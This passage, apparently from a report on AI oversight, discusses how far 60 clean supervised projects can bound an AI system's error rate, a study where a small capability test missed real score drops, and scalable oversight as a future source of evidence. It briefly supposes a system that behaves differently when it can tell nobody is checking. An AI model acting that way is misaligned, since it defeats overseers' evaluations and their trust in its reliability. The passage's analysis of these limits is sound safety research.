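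Finally, the 60 projects must be typical of the system's later work. Supervisors should take them from the real work as it arrives instead of choosing tidy examples. If the system later gets harder projects, or behaves differently when it can tell that nobody is checking, the bound no longer applies. The bound also doesn't measure how bad an error might be. A system that makes one catastrophic mistake in 10,000 projects would almost certainly complete 60 without making one.

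Chen and colleagues' study shows how little a passed check can mean. Their check for damage to a model's general abilities included a 200-prompt test of following instructions. Scores on this test fell for the reported method on all ten alignment failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. All ten methods still passed, because with so few prompts a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged.

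A developer that needs an error rate near 0.1 percent will therefore need evidence beyond a count of clean projects. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible sources, neither of which is ready. Researchers might come to understand how training on easy tasks affects behavior on hard ones well enough to predict it. Or they might use scalable oversight, methods that help people judge work too difficult to judge directly, for example by breaking one large judgment into smaller ones. But experts would still disagree about some of the smaller judgments, and existing methods can't combine answers well when they may all be wrong for the same reason.
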